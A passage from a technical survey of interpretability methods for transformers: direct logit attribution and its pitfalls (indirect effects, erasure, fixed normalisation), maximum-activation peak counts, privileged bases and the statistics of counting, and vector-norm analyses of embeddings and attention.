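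The choice of score affects which positions appear to matter. If a researcher attributes the logit of "Italy" minus the logit of "Spain", the relation heads' contributions mostly cancel, because these heads raise both countries' logits. Chughtai and colleagues make this criticism of earlier work on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". Scoring "Mary" against "John" isolates how the model chooses between the names but leaves out the computation that makes it expect a name. Chughtai and colleagues therefore also tracked the logits of other facts about the subject and other possible answers to the relation.

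### Attention weights and contributions

Before researchers attributed scores to source positions, many studies looked only at attention weights. In the four-position example, the weights at positions 2 and 3 are equal, but the contributions are 4 and 0. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) gives a similar example, using a question whose answer is the name "Yuki". One head puts 30% of its attention on "Eiffel Tower" but adds almost nothing to the logit of "Yuki". Another puts only 8% of its attention there but adds 1.3 to that logit.

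They tested whether this difference matters on NoLiMa, a benchmark that hides one relevant fact in a text of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens and asks a question that the model cannot answer by copying words. To score each head, they added up the contributions from the relevant passage and subtracted those from the rest of the text, scaled to the same length. They then disabled the highest-scoring heads by replacing each head's query vector with its average, so the head's attention no longer depended on the prompt in the usual way.

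In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, disabling the top 50 heads by contribution reduced the score for overlap with the right answer from 0.401 to 0.000. Disabling 50 heads chosen by an older method, which looks for heads that attend to the token the model then outputs, left the score at 0.292. Disabling random heads made little difference. A version of the new method that ranked heads by attention weights instead of contributions left a score of 0.148. In the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, however, disabling the attention version's top 20 heads did more damage, leaving a score of 0.118, against 0.369 for the top 20 by contribution. Across the six models tested, measuring what heads write was still more reliable than measuring where they attend.

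Since the method selects heads that write towards the answer, removing them might lower the answer's score even if they retrieved nothing. As a control, Gema and colleagues disabled the heads with the most negative scores, which they describe as contributing to the answer from outside the relevant passage, and performance stayed near normal. But a head also gets a negative score if it writes *against* the answer from within the passage, which weakens this control. Their tests on other tasks are more convincing. Disabling the selected heads left simple arithmetic and the recall of well-known facts intact, so the model does not need these heads to produce answers in general.

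In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) also use attribution by source position to handle conflicting instructions. If the system prompt asks for English and the user asks for French, the model should obey the system prompt. For each head, they compared how much each instruction contributed to the logit of the first output token. In heads where the user's instruction contributed more, they enlarged the value vectors at the system prompt's positions and shrank those at the user's. For fixed attention weights, scaling a value vector scales its direct contribution by the same factor. On one set of conflicts, Llama-3.1-8B's obedience to the system prompt rose from 6.8% to 83.5%. The improvement alone does not prove that attribution chose the best heads, since the same edit to other heads might also have worked.

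### The last writer gets the credit

Direct attribution traces the answer back only one step. If an earlier head in the four-position example had copied the 2 from a previous word into position 2, position 2 would still contribute 4 and the previous word would still contribute 0. Chughtai and colleagues warn that their split could mislead in long prompts, where models may store information on intermediate tokens. They saw signs of this even in short prompts. In mixed heads, the contribution from the relation's tokens often favoured the correct country, apparently because earlier layers had copied information about the subject to those tokens.

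The same problem affects components. Gao and Gao studied prompts that list short sentences, each followed by an arrow and an arbitrary label, so complaints might be labeled "bar" and compliments "foo". The prompt ends with a new sentence and an arrow, and the model has to supply the right label. In Qwen3-4B, about ninety "reader" heads in the upper layers attend from the last arrow to the labels of similar sentences and copy those labels. The table shows which components write the logit difference between the right and wrong labels in prompts with twelve examples, and how each contribution changes when the researchers alter the prompt to make the other label right.

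| Components at the last arrow | Contribution | Change when the right label flips |
|---|---|---|
| Attention in layers 21–29, where most readers are | +0.14 | −0.36 |
| Attention in layers 30–35 | +0.66 | −1.12 |
| Late MLPs | −0.11 | +0.25 |
| Whole model | +0.68 | −1.33 |

Gao and Gao took the outputs of just twenty readers from a prompt with the opposite answer and inserted them into the original run, which produced 60% of the full change in the logit difference. They also held later components at their original values to see which route the readers' information took. Between a quarter and a third of the effect went through late attention heads, about 40% went through late MLPs, and the remaining third went straight to the logits. Direct attribution assigns only this last third to the readers, and the direct contributions alone would suggest that the answer comes from layers 30–35.

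Disabling the heads with the largest direct contributions had less effect than their contributions suggested. Gao and Gao predicted that disabling the seven largest contributors in layers 30–35 would reduce the logit difference by 0.3 to 0.5. It fell by 0.16, with a confidence interval that included zero. The relay also does not occur in every model. In Llama-3.2-3B, holding the late components fixed did not weaken the readers' effect, so the readers seem to write directly to the logits. The size of the error therefore depends on the model, and the attributions alone are not enough to estimate it.

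A component's direct and indirect effects can have opposite signs. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) examines whether a model can detect that researchers have added a concept to its activations. The study splits MLP outputs into interpretable features and ranks them by their direct contribution to the answer "Yes". Removing the 200 features that contributed most to "Yes" had no measurable effect on how often the model detected the concept. Removing fewer than 200 features that directly lowered the score for "Yes" reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. These features must increase detection through later components by more than they directly reduce it.

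Such errors make it hard to choose a cut-off for which components matter. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026), a study of models that find formulas to fit data, reports that direct attribution consistently selected larger sets of components than patching did and had no principled threshold for stopping.

One remedy is to follow contributions through the whole model. *DePass* (2025) splits the vector at every position into one part for each input token and carries the parts forward through every layer. At the end, the parts still add up to the answer's logit, but each belongs to an original token instead of the position where a late head read the information. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) passes the answer's unembedding row backwards through a linear approximation of each layer, which gives an "effective" answer direction for every earlier site. The dot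 product of a site's vector with this direction then includes indirect routes to the answer.

Jantsch and colleagues erased the input tokens that each method ranked highest and, separately, erased all the others. If a ranking is good, the right answer should become much less probable when the top tokens are erased and stay probable when only they remain. On factual completions with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the combined score was 28.1 for their own backward method, 16.3 for DePass and 19.6 for attention weights in the last layer alone. On film reviews, the scores were 30.2, −15.8 and 11.9. DePass scored below last-layer attention weights on both tasks, even though its parts add up exactly. The backward method scored highest on both, although it approximates attention and so gives up the exact sum.

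### Contributions that cancel

Attributions can add up exactly and still mislead, because the sum describes only the original run. This is Hewitt's objection to calling the stream linear. Suppose an early head adds 3 to the "yes" direction, and a later head copies that value with its sign reversed, adding −3. The attributions are +3 and −3, and their total of zero is correct. But removing the early head leaves the later head with nothing to copy, so it adds zero and the logit difference doesn't change, even though the early head's attribution was +3.

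*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2024) reports this kind of erasure in GELU-4L, a small four-layer language model. The ratio a · b / ‖b‖² measures how much of a head's output b remains in a later stream vector a, and is 1 if the output is fully there and 0 if it is gone. For L0H2, a head in the first layer, the ratio stayed near 1 through the second layer and fell to 0.12 after the third layer's attention heads had written their outputs.

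Six of the eight heads in the third layer, L2H2 to L2H7, wrote in the opposite direction to L0H2 and together removed about 91% of its output. To check that the six heads were responding to L0H2, the researchers subtracted its output from the vectors these heads use to compute their values. The ratio then stayed at 0.91. Across 30 texts, L0H2's direct contribution to the logit difference between the top two predictions had a correlation of −0.70 with the part of the six heads' contribution that depended on L0H2. On average, the six heads cancelled about 61% of L0H2's apparent contribution.

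The researchers then wrote four prompts in which L0H2 would seem important. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model gave "bottom" a logit 1.07 higher than "top", and according to direct attribution, L0H2 contributed to this difference. But when the researchers gave L0H2 unrelated text as input, its attribution stayed the same. It also stayed the same for "State" after "I went to university at Michigan", and in the other two prompts. L0H2 writes a vector that happens to point towards these tokens whatever the text, and later heads remove most of it. Unrelated input greatly changed the results for the other heads with the largest attributions, as expected of heads that use the prompt.

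Janiak and colleagues recommend testing prompts with different right answers, because a head that always favours "bottom" will help on some prompts and hurt on others, so its average effect will be small. They also recommend combining attribution with activation patching, which includes indirect effects, although other components may compensate for the change. Their study shows that erasure can mislead attribution, but it covers only one head in a very small model, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

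Late components can also lower the correct answer's score. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, asked models how many times a letter occurs in a word, with answers from 1 to 3. The models did little better than chance. Qwen2.5-3B nearly always answered 1, and LLaMA-3.2-3B gave all three answers about equally often. Yet in most layers, a linear classifier could recover the right count from the vector at the word's last token with more than 80% accuracy, including when the model answered wrongly.

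Datta and colleagues used the logit lens to track the probability of the model's eventual answer minus the probability of the correct one. In Qwen, this gap grew by about 4 percentage points in the second-to-last MLP, 9 points in the final layer's attention and 8 points in the final MLP. In LLaMA, the final MLP added about 7.5 points and the final layer's attention added almost nothing. They conclude that late components suppress a correct answer the model has already computed.

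The evidence for suppression is weaker than the evidence that the count is present. The lens results include only prompts the model got wrong, so the gap had to be positive at the end. The gap would also have grown if the earlier layers had favoured no answer and the last layers had added a preference for 1. Accuracy was also lower at the position that produces the answer than at the word, so some information may never have reached that position. Patching offers some support for suppression. In Qwen, replacing one late head's output with its output from a prompt where the count was correct made the correct answer less likely, by 10–15% of the difference between the two prompts.

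A position can supply the answer even when the answer's final logit is low. For example, the position could contribute +5 to the logit difference and the final MLP −5.5, leaving a wrong answer with a difference of −0.5. Researchers therefore need to report positive and negative contributions separately, since percentages of the total become meaningless when large terms cancel. Negative contributions can also be useful. In the label task, Gao and Gao found 24 heads that write against the most recent label. Disabling them nearly tripled the logit difference in favour of the correct answer, but left the model biased towards whichever label came last.

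### The fixed normalisation scale

The contributions add up exactly only because ρ is fixed at its value from the original run. Removing one component's output would change the root mean square of the final vector, and therefore the size of every other contribution.

Suppose the final vector is (3, 4), one component contributed (3, 0) to it, and the second coordinate gives the answer's logit after normalization. Dividing the vector by its root mean square, 3.54, gives a logit of 1.13. The component added nothing to the second coordinate, so its attribution is zero. Without the component, the vector would be (0, 4), its root mean square would be 2.83, and the logit would be 1.41. The component therefore lowered the logit by 0.28, only by making the vector longer.

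Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured this error in GPT-2 Small. For each head, they compared the attribution with the true direct effect, which they found by subtracting the head's output from the final vector and recalculating the normalisation. Over 1,000 texts, the average error was 49% of the average true effect, with a confidence interval of 30% to 66%. They also fine-tuned GPT-2 models to work without normalisation, which slightly reduced their performance. In the small version, the error fell to zero.

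That 49% applies to the logit of a single token. For a component that wrote c, the attribution differs from the true direct effect by

w · (x − c) × (1/ρ′ − 1/ρ),

where ρ′ is the root mean square without c. The error is thus proportional to the score that the rest of the vector supplies. If w stands for the difference between two answers that nearly tie, this score may be close to zero and the error small, even when the individual logits are large. The ranking of components can also survive. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023), direct readouts of important neurons and measurements of their direct effects by patching differed only in magnitude. Recomputing the normalisation without each of the main contributors is a cheap check, because it doesn't require running the model again.

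### From logits to probabilities

Contributions that add up as logits don't add up as probabilities. For example, suppose there are two possible answers, and two components each add 2 to the logit difference between them, which starts at zero. The first component raises the probability of the right answer from 50% to 88%, and the second raises it from 88% to 98%. In the opposite order, the other component would get the 38-point increase. *TPA* (2025), a method for detecting made-up statements in answers based on retrieved documents, uses logits to divide an attention layer's change in probability among its heads, because the probability changes for individual heads don't sum to the change for the whole layer.

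Nguyen (2026), in *IG-Lens*, proposes an attribution that does add up in probabilities. It fixes the order by following the vector at one position through a chosen series of layers, starting from a baseline, the average vector over the sequence. Each layer's share is an integral of the probability's rate of change along the straight line from the previous chosen vector to the current one. The normalisation and the conversion to probabilities are both inside the integral, so neither has to stay fixed. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the integral equals the difference between its endpoints:

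share of layer ℓ = p(h at ℓ) − p(h at the previous chosen layer),

where p is the probability that the logit lens gives to the answer. The shares add up to the final probability minus the baseline's. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model writing "The capital of Vietnam is Hanoi", the share for "capital" was 0.96 at layer 12, the first chosen layer in the published table, and −0.08 at layer 14. The last piece of "Hanoi" received 0.59 of its probability at layer 16, the final layer.

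Since each share is the difference between two logit lens readings, IG-Lens misses whatever the lens misses. The shares also depend on which layers the researcher includes. For example, the 0.96 for "capital" covers everything between the baseline and layer 12. The method divides probability among layers only, so it cannot identify which head or source position supplied it. Nguyen acknowledges that it ignores a layer's effects through later components and recommends component attribution to anyone who wants the total effect. But direct logit attribution leaves out those indirect effects too. For a yes-or-no question, the logit difference is usually the better quantity to divide, because researchers can split it by head and by source position.

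## What does counting where activations peak show?

The logit lens and direct logit attribution both use the unembedding, so they find only information that raises or lowers the scores of particular tokens. A maximum-activation count doesn't use the unembedding. It looks at units, where a unit is any single number that the model computes at every position, such as one coordinate of the residual stream. For each unit and prompt, researchers record the position where the unit's absolute activation is largest. They then tally these peaks by position:

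count(i) = number of unit–prompt pairs whose largest |activation| is at position i.

The hope is that a model holds much of what it needs at positions where many units peak.

In the "yes" prompt of the four-position example, the three coordinates peak at position 1 (value 12), position 3 (value 3) and position 2 (value 2). Positions 1, 2 and 3 therefore each have a count of one, and position 4 has a count of zero. Position 2 supplies most of the answer's score, but it has the same count as position 3 and the start token at position 1, which supply none.

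### Choices in the count

The units can be stream coordinates, MLP neurons, or the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a separate network trained to express each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set.

Researchers must also choose whether to compare absolute or signed values. In the "no" prompt, the third coordinate is −2 at position 2 and 0 everywhere else, so using signed values would place its peak anywhere except position 2. Strongly negative activations can matter in real models too. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) found that neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

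A count can include each unit's top k positions instead of only the highest, which keeps near-ties but also adds weaker responses. It can also be limited to units whose activations differ between answers. Subtracting the "no" vectors from the "yes" vectors in the example gives (0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 4), (0, 6, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The first coordinate drops out because it is always zero, leaving one peak each for positions 2 and 3. In a real model, researchers should select the differing units on one set of prompts and count their peaks on another. Otherwise, units that differed by chance will appear to peak where they happened to differ.

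### How well documented is the method?

"Maximum-activation count" is not a standard name. No published study appears to use exactly this tally to locate task information, but several use similar measures. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas that a model adopts, averages each SAE feature's activation over prompts at each selected position and keeps the position with the highest average. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) instead records the largest activation of any unit at each position. In the text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", the extreme values were mainly at "Summer" and the first full stop.

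*FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) counts how often each neuron is among the most active 1% in its layer, but only at the last token of the prompt. According to the study, ranking several positions together would confuse differences between positions with differences between representations. Its results also show why a count should exclude the answer. At the first token of the answer, a classifier reached 66% accuracy at layer 0 because that token revealed the answer. At the last prompt token, accuracy was 25%, which is chance.

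*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to counting peaks, but it counts where features are active, not where they peak. It compares Gemma 2 2B before and after chat training using a crosscoder, which is like an SAE but learns one set of features for both models. Of the features specific to the chat model, 40% were active mainly on template tokens, the special tokens that separate the user's messages from the model's replies.

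Minder and colleagues then tested whether those positions mattered by running the chat model's later layers on the base model's middle-layer vectors, substituting the chat model's own vectors only at template tokens. Adding the most chat-specific half of the features at every position had closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions over the opening tokens of the reply, and the substitution closed at least as much. This is much stronger evidence than the 40% figure because it tests whether the model uses the information at those positions, not only whether it is there. The substitution also left part of the gap open, so some of what chat training changed lies at other positions.

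### Why the axes matter

A count of stream coordinates depends on the choice of axes. The table gives the same "yes" vectors along three new perpendicular axes.

| New axis | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1)/√3 | 6.93 | 1.73 | 2.31 | 0.87 |
| (1, −1, 0)/√2 | 8.49 | 0.71 | −1.41 | 0.35 |
| (1, 1, −2)/√6 | 4.90 | −1.22 | 1.63 | 0.61 |

All three coordinates now peak at position 1 because each new axis points partly along the old first axis, where the start token has a value of 12. Matching rotations of the matrices leave a model's answers unchanged, so the change in the count reflects only the choice of axes.

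The same thing happens in higher dimensions. A vector's coordinate along a randomly chosen axis combines a little of each of the vector's components, so longer vectors tend to have larger coordinates along every axis. With arbitrary axes, the count therefore mostly measures vector length indirectly. For example, if a prompt has 20 positions with vectors in random directions, and one vector is ten times as long as the others, about 83% of coordinates will peak at its position.

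Counting peaks in the differences between answers removes the start token, but the counts still depend on the choice of axes. Along the new axes, position 3 has two peaks and position 2 has one, instead of one each.

A count therefore makes sense only if the axes have a special role in the model. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* tests this for stream coordinates using kurtosis, which measures how much a few extreme values dominate a set of numbers. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. Numbers from a normal distribution have a kurtosis of 3. If 99 coordinates are 1 or −1, in nearly equal numbers, and the hundredth is 20, the kurtosis is about 63. A random rotation would spread the 20 over all the coordinates, changing each by about 2, and the kurtosis would fall to about 3.

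In a 200-million-parameter model, the Anthropic researchers found a kurtosis far above 3 along the original axes and almost exactly 3 after a random rotation. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates were "outlier dimensions", meaning that their absolute value exceeded 6 somewhere in the test text. The researchers also trained models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the components. These models performed as well as the original, but their stream coordinates had a kurtosis of about 3. Special coordinates therefore seem to be an unnecessary side effect of training. The researchers suspected that the Adam optimiser was the cause. *S2D* (2026) cites later evidence supporting this suspicion, which shows that models trained with Adam develop extreme outlier dimensions, while models trained with plain gradient descent have much lower kurtosis.

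A dimension can stand out without carrying information about the task. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) found that one to five "rogue" dimensions often dominated standard measures of similarity between vectors in four older language models. In the second-to-last layer of one model, XLNet, a single dimension accounted for 99.6% of the average cosine similarity between random words. But the dimensions that dominated similarity were not the ones that most affected the models' predictions when each was set to zero in turn. The rogue dimensions correlated strongly with a token's position and with punctuation.

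Outlier dimensions can also be essential to a model while carrying little information about the current text. *Quantizing Recurrent Language Models Is Easier Than You Think* (2026) reports that removing the largest one from the input to the position-mixing layers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 15.7 to 448.7. Replacing the dimension with its average over tokens raised perplexity only to 16.9, so the model needed the large value but hardly needed its variation from token to token.

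The coordinates are not comparable between models either. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026), Oskin trained 12-layer models that differed only in their random seed. Two of them, once aligned by their unembeddings, represented the same concepts in nearly perpendicular sets of directions. Oskin also built 13 rotations into 25 training runs, and all the models reached the same quality. A count that depends on particular coordinates may therefore change when a model is retrained.

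MLP neurons are a better unit. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2024) explains that the MLP applies its non-linear function to each neuron separately, so rotating the neurons would change what the model computes. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons describe computations about as sparsely as SAE features do. SAE features also avoid arbitrary coordinates, but they depend on how researchers trained the SAE. A count of SAE features at one layer can also miss features that are active at the next. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues trained one SAE on all layers at once and found that a feature was often active at only one layer for a given token.

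### What would the count be by chance?

Some positions are more likely than others to hold a unit's peak. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that over 98% of vocabulary items produce extreme activations as the first token, whatever they mean. A better baseline than an equal share for each position (5% in a 20-token prompt) is the count for the same units on prompts with the same format but a different task, or the count after shuffling the words. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025), which studies how activations change over layers, uses such a shuffle and leaves the start token in place. If a position keeps its share of the peaks after the shuffle, that share does not depend on the meaning of the text.

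Researchers can also correct for large constant values by standardising each unit separately at each position, which means subtracting its average over prompts and dividing by its standard deviation. In the four-position example, the start token's 12 then drops out because it never varies. However, the second coordinate becomes ±1 at both positions 3 and 4, although it originally varied six times as much at position 3. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) instead divides each unit by its own highest activation to choose neurons for a word. That would not help here, because it changes how units rank against each other but not where each one peaks.

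Standardising exposes a deeper problem with looking for peaks. Suppose that in a 20-token prompt, a unit at position 7 is exactly +1 when the answer is "yes" and −1 when it is "no", and that its values at the other 19 positions are drawn at random from a standard normal distribution. The unit identifies the answer perfectly at position 7, but it peaks there in only about one prompt in 1,400, because at least one of the other 19 values almost always exceeds 1 in absolute value. Counting peaks favours rare extreme values, so it can miss the answer to a balanced yes-or-no question, which produces moderate values in every prompt.

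It is better to compare the two answers before looking for a peak. For each unit and position, researchers can calculate

effect = (average over "yes" prompts − average over "no" prompts) / standard deviation within each answer,

and record the position where the absolute effect is largest. They can then shuffle the "yes" and "no" labels among the prompts, repeat the whole procedure many times and see how high the count at any position rises by chance. The repeated procedure must include any selection of units. Shuffling labels tests nothing in the original count, which never uses them.

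Taking the highest count from the whole map in each shuffle also corrects for searching many places. A map of 30 positions and 80 layers has 2,400 sites, of which about 120 would pass a 5% significance test by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a brain-scanning experiment in which a dead salmon appeared to respond to human emotions because the researchers had not corrected for the number of tests. The paper also points out that several interpretability methods give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Repeating a count on an untrained copy of the model would show how much of the pattern comes from the prompts and the architecture alone.

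### Thousands of peaks from a few prompts

A count over 4,096 units and 20 prompts contains 81,920 peaks, but these are not independent observations. If one vector in a prompt is unusually long, thousands of units may peak at its position because of its length.

Let m be the number of units, N the total number of peaks and ρ the average correlation between two units in the same prompt, in whether they peak at a given position. If the prompts are independent, the peaks carry as much information about that position's share as

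N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent observations. With a modest ρ of 0.2, the 81,920 peaks are worth only about 100. If the position has 30% of the peaks, treating them all as independent gives a standard error of 0.16 percentage points, while the correct figure is about 4.6 points. A rival position with 25% would seem far behind in the first case and could easily be level in the second.

Adding units hardly helps. Even with a million units, the 20 prompts would still provide only about as much information as 100 independent observations. Researchers should instead calculate each position's share of the peaks within each prompt and use that position's 20 shares as the data. If the prompts come from ten pairs that differ in one word, the effective sample size is closer to ten.

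### What a peak means

Which units peak at a position, and which inputs make them peak, can depend on the dataset. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the meaning of "neurons" in BERT by finding the ten sentences that activated each one most. These neurons were coordinates of the last-layer vector at the special token that opens every input. Among Quora questions, coordinate 221 responded most to those about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia sentences, it responded most to historical events with dates, and among sentences from novels, to people taking out documents and other objects.

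Two annotators working for Bolukbasi and colleagues both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of ten sentences that most activated a coordinate, compared with 14% of randomly chosen sets. But they also both found one in 82% of the sets for random directions, so the patterns gave no evidence that coordinates were special. On average, a coordinate had 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to each dataset occupying its own region of BERT's vector space, where neighbouring sentences resemble each other, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction have something in common. They recommend testing on several datasets. A count of the positions where activations peak needs the same check with differently worded prompts.

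Searching a larger dataset doesn't guarantee finding a unit's true peak. In *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write text that activates a chosen direction. For 30% of SAE features, its text activated the feature more strongly than anything in the corpus they had searched.

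Some units peak at the same place whatever the task. Voita and colleagues found neurons in the OPT family of models that are active only in certain ranges of positions, regardless of the text. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten such neurons together covered every position. Larger models had fewer of these positional neurons but more that detect particular tokens. The 66-billion-parameter model had 5,351 neurons that responded to only one to five tokens, usually variants of the same word. Voita and colleagues excluded the start token from this analysis because it accounted for most of the activations of many neurons.

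Units that detect position or specific tokens can create a cluster of peaks at a question mark or a name that has nothing to do with the answer. Researchers can find these units by measuring how much of the variance in a unit's activation the token's position explains, and how much the token's identity explains. *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) used this test on translation models and found that many of its top-ranked neurons tracked position.

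A high activation also doesn't show what a unit adds to the stream. Over 80% of the token detectors in OPT wrote against the token that activated them, which suggests that they help remove information about the current word. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that promotes "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper, but an automatic description of the text that activates the neuron does not mention "John".

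Information spread thinly over many units may produce no peaks. Suppose that at one position, each of 400 units differs between "yes" and "no" prompts by a fifth of a standard deviation, with independent noise. Classifying prompts by a single unit would be correct only 54% of the time, but using the sum of all 400, with signs flipped where needed so that the differences add up, would be correct about 98% of the time. A trained probe could find this information, but counting peaks would probably miss it. Information can also be spread over positions. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) compares features learned from single tokens with features learned from the average vector over a whole reply. On one text with wrong arithmetic, the single-token features captured the digits and the numerical reasoning but not the error.

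Researchers dispute how often models rely on weakly active units. Tigges and colleagues zeroed the weakest 92.2% of neurons in Qwen3.6's selected experts, the sub-networks that process a given token, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), tested 23 models with the same limit on loss. The share of neurons needed fell as models grew, but the number rose, from about 14,000 per token in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 286,000 in the largest. Even if weak activations contribute little, there can be hundreds of thousands of strong ones at a single position. Many of these neurons may be even more active elsewhere in the prompt, and a count would then place their peaks there instead.

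## What do vector norms reveal about where information lies?

Counts of peaks along arbitrary axes mostly measure each vector's length, which some researchers measure directly. The length, or norm, of a vector x, written ‖x‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. Rotating the axes does not change the norm, and computing it requires neither training nor the unembedding. Researchers who use norms to locate information assume that a model's longer vectors contain more relevant information.

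"Embedding norm analysis" can mean measuring any of these vectors:

| Vector | Norm | What the norm depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The learned embedding of token t | ‖e(t)‖ | The token alone |
| The residual stream vector at layer ℓ, position i | ‖h(ℓ, i)‖ | The text up to position i |
| What a head moves from position j to position i | α(i, j) × ‖f(x_j)‖ | The head and the text up to position i |

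In the last row, α is the attention weight, x_j is the vector the head reads at position j, and f applies the head's value and output matrices to x_j. Some models, such as GPT-2, also learn an embedding for each position, and that embedding's norm is the same for every prompt. Llama models have no such embeddings, because they encode position by rotating queries and keys.

The four-position example gives these values:

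| Norm | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual vector, "yes" prompt | 12 | 2.24 | 3.16 | 1.12 |
| Residual vector, "no" prompt | 12 | 2.24 | 3.16 | 1.12 |
| What the head moves to position 4, either prompt | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The start token has by far the longest residual vector but carries no information about the answer. The residual norms are the same for both prompts, because reversing a coordinate's sign does not change a vector's length. The norm of what the head moves correctly singles out position 2, but it is also the same for "yes" and "no".

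### Embeddings of informative words

The norm of a word's embedding does reflect how informative the word usually is. Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira (2022), in *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain*, studied skip-gram embeddings, an older technique that gives each word one fixed vector and trains it to predict the words nearby. They found that the squared norm tracks the word's information gain,

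gain(w) = Σ p(c | w) × ln[p(c | w) / p(c)], summed over neighbouring words c,

where p(c) is how common c is overall and p(c | w) is how common it is near w. For example, suppose there are only two possible neighbours, which are equally common overall. A word that appears equally often with each has a gain of 0, while a word that appears with one of them 90% of the time has a gain of 0.37.

Oyama and colleagues explain this with the theory of exponential families. In its simplest form, p(c | w) is proportional to p(c) × exp(u · v_c), where u is the embedding of w and v_c is a vector for the neighbour c. If u is zero, w provides no information about its neighbours. If u is small, the information gain is about half the variance of u · v_c over neighbours, and doubling the length of u quadruples that variance. The relationship held after they removed the effects of word frequency, and the norm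 also helped identify keywords and proper nouns.

A token's embedding is the same in every prompt. "Paris" has the same embedding norm in a question about the city's population as in a list of first names. The norm can therefore be used to guess which words are likely to matter, but not to find where the model stores the answer after processing them.

Training on a single task can also make embeddings reflect importance for that task. In *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens*, Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues (2025) analyse a one-layer attention model that classifies texts as positive or negative. For each token s, they count its occurrences in positive texts, subtract those in negative texts, and divide by the number of tokens in the dataset. In a dataset of 5,000 tokens, a word that occurs 20 times in positive reviews and never in negative ones has a score a(s)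 of 0.004. After one training step of size η, the token's embedding is

new embedding = old embedding + (η/2) × a(s) × v + a small error,

where v is the direction the model uses to produce its output. They then train the embedding of a special classification token, which determines where the model attends. They prove that if its direction settles, the model's attention selects every token that predicts the label.

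The proof assumes that each text contains exactly one such token, which never occurs with the opposite label, and that every other token is equally common with both labels. It also keeps v fixed, freezes the word embeddings after the first step and requires very high-dimensional embeddings. Even then, attention may select some irrelevant tokens too. Experiments on film and Yelp reviews showed a similar pattern in one- and two-layer models with all embeddings trained.

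This theory concerns embeddings' dot products with particular directions and has only indirect consequences for their length. A random starting embedding is almost perpendicular to v, so adding a multiple of v makes it longer. The embeddings of equally strong positive and negative words lengthen by the same amount, so only their directions show which label each word predicts. Since a(s) counts occurrences, the embeddings of frequent predictive words also grow more than those of rare ones. In ordinary language models, however, rare words tend to have the longest embeddings, so a long embedding does not mean the same thing in every model.

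### What attention moves

Direct logit attribution has shown that attention weights alone can exaggerate a position's importance. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed a correction that does not require choosing an answer token. A head's output is a sum of vectors α f(x), one for each source position, so they measured the length of each vector.

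BERT's heads attend heavily to the separator, a special token that marks the end of a paragraph, yet earlier work had found that changing these attention weights hardly affected the model's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues applied their norm-based analysis to BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages and found that the separator contributes little because its transformed vector f(x) is short where its attention weight is large. The rank correlation between attention weight and the length of f(x) was −0.69 for separators and only −0.06 for ordinary words. This supports the idea that a head attends to the separator when it has nothing useful to copy.

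Frequent words also had shorter transformed vectors. A word's rarity had a rank correlation of 0.75 with ‖f(x)‖ but only 0.06 with attention weight. In a German-to-English translation model, the norms matched source words to their translations more accurately than the attention weights did.

*Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) extended the same team's analysis to include the residual connection and layer normalisation. It compared the length of the vector contributed by other positions with the length of the vector contributed by the position itself. Other positions supplied 97% of the total in BERT-base when measured by attention weights, and 85% when measured by the norms of the vectors that attention moves. Their share fell to 22% with the residual connection included, and to 19% with normalisation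 as well. Each layer therefore changes a position's vector less than the attention weights suggest, although a contribution that makes up a small share of the length can still contain the whole answer.

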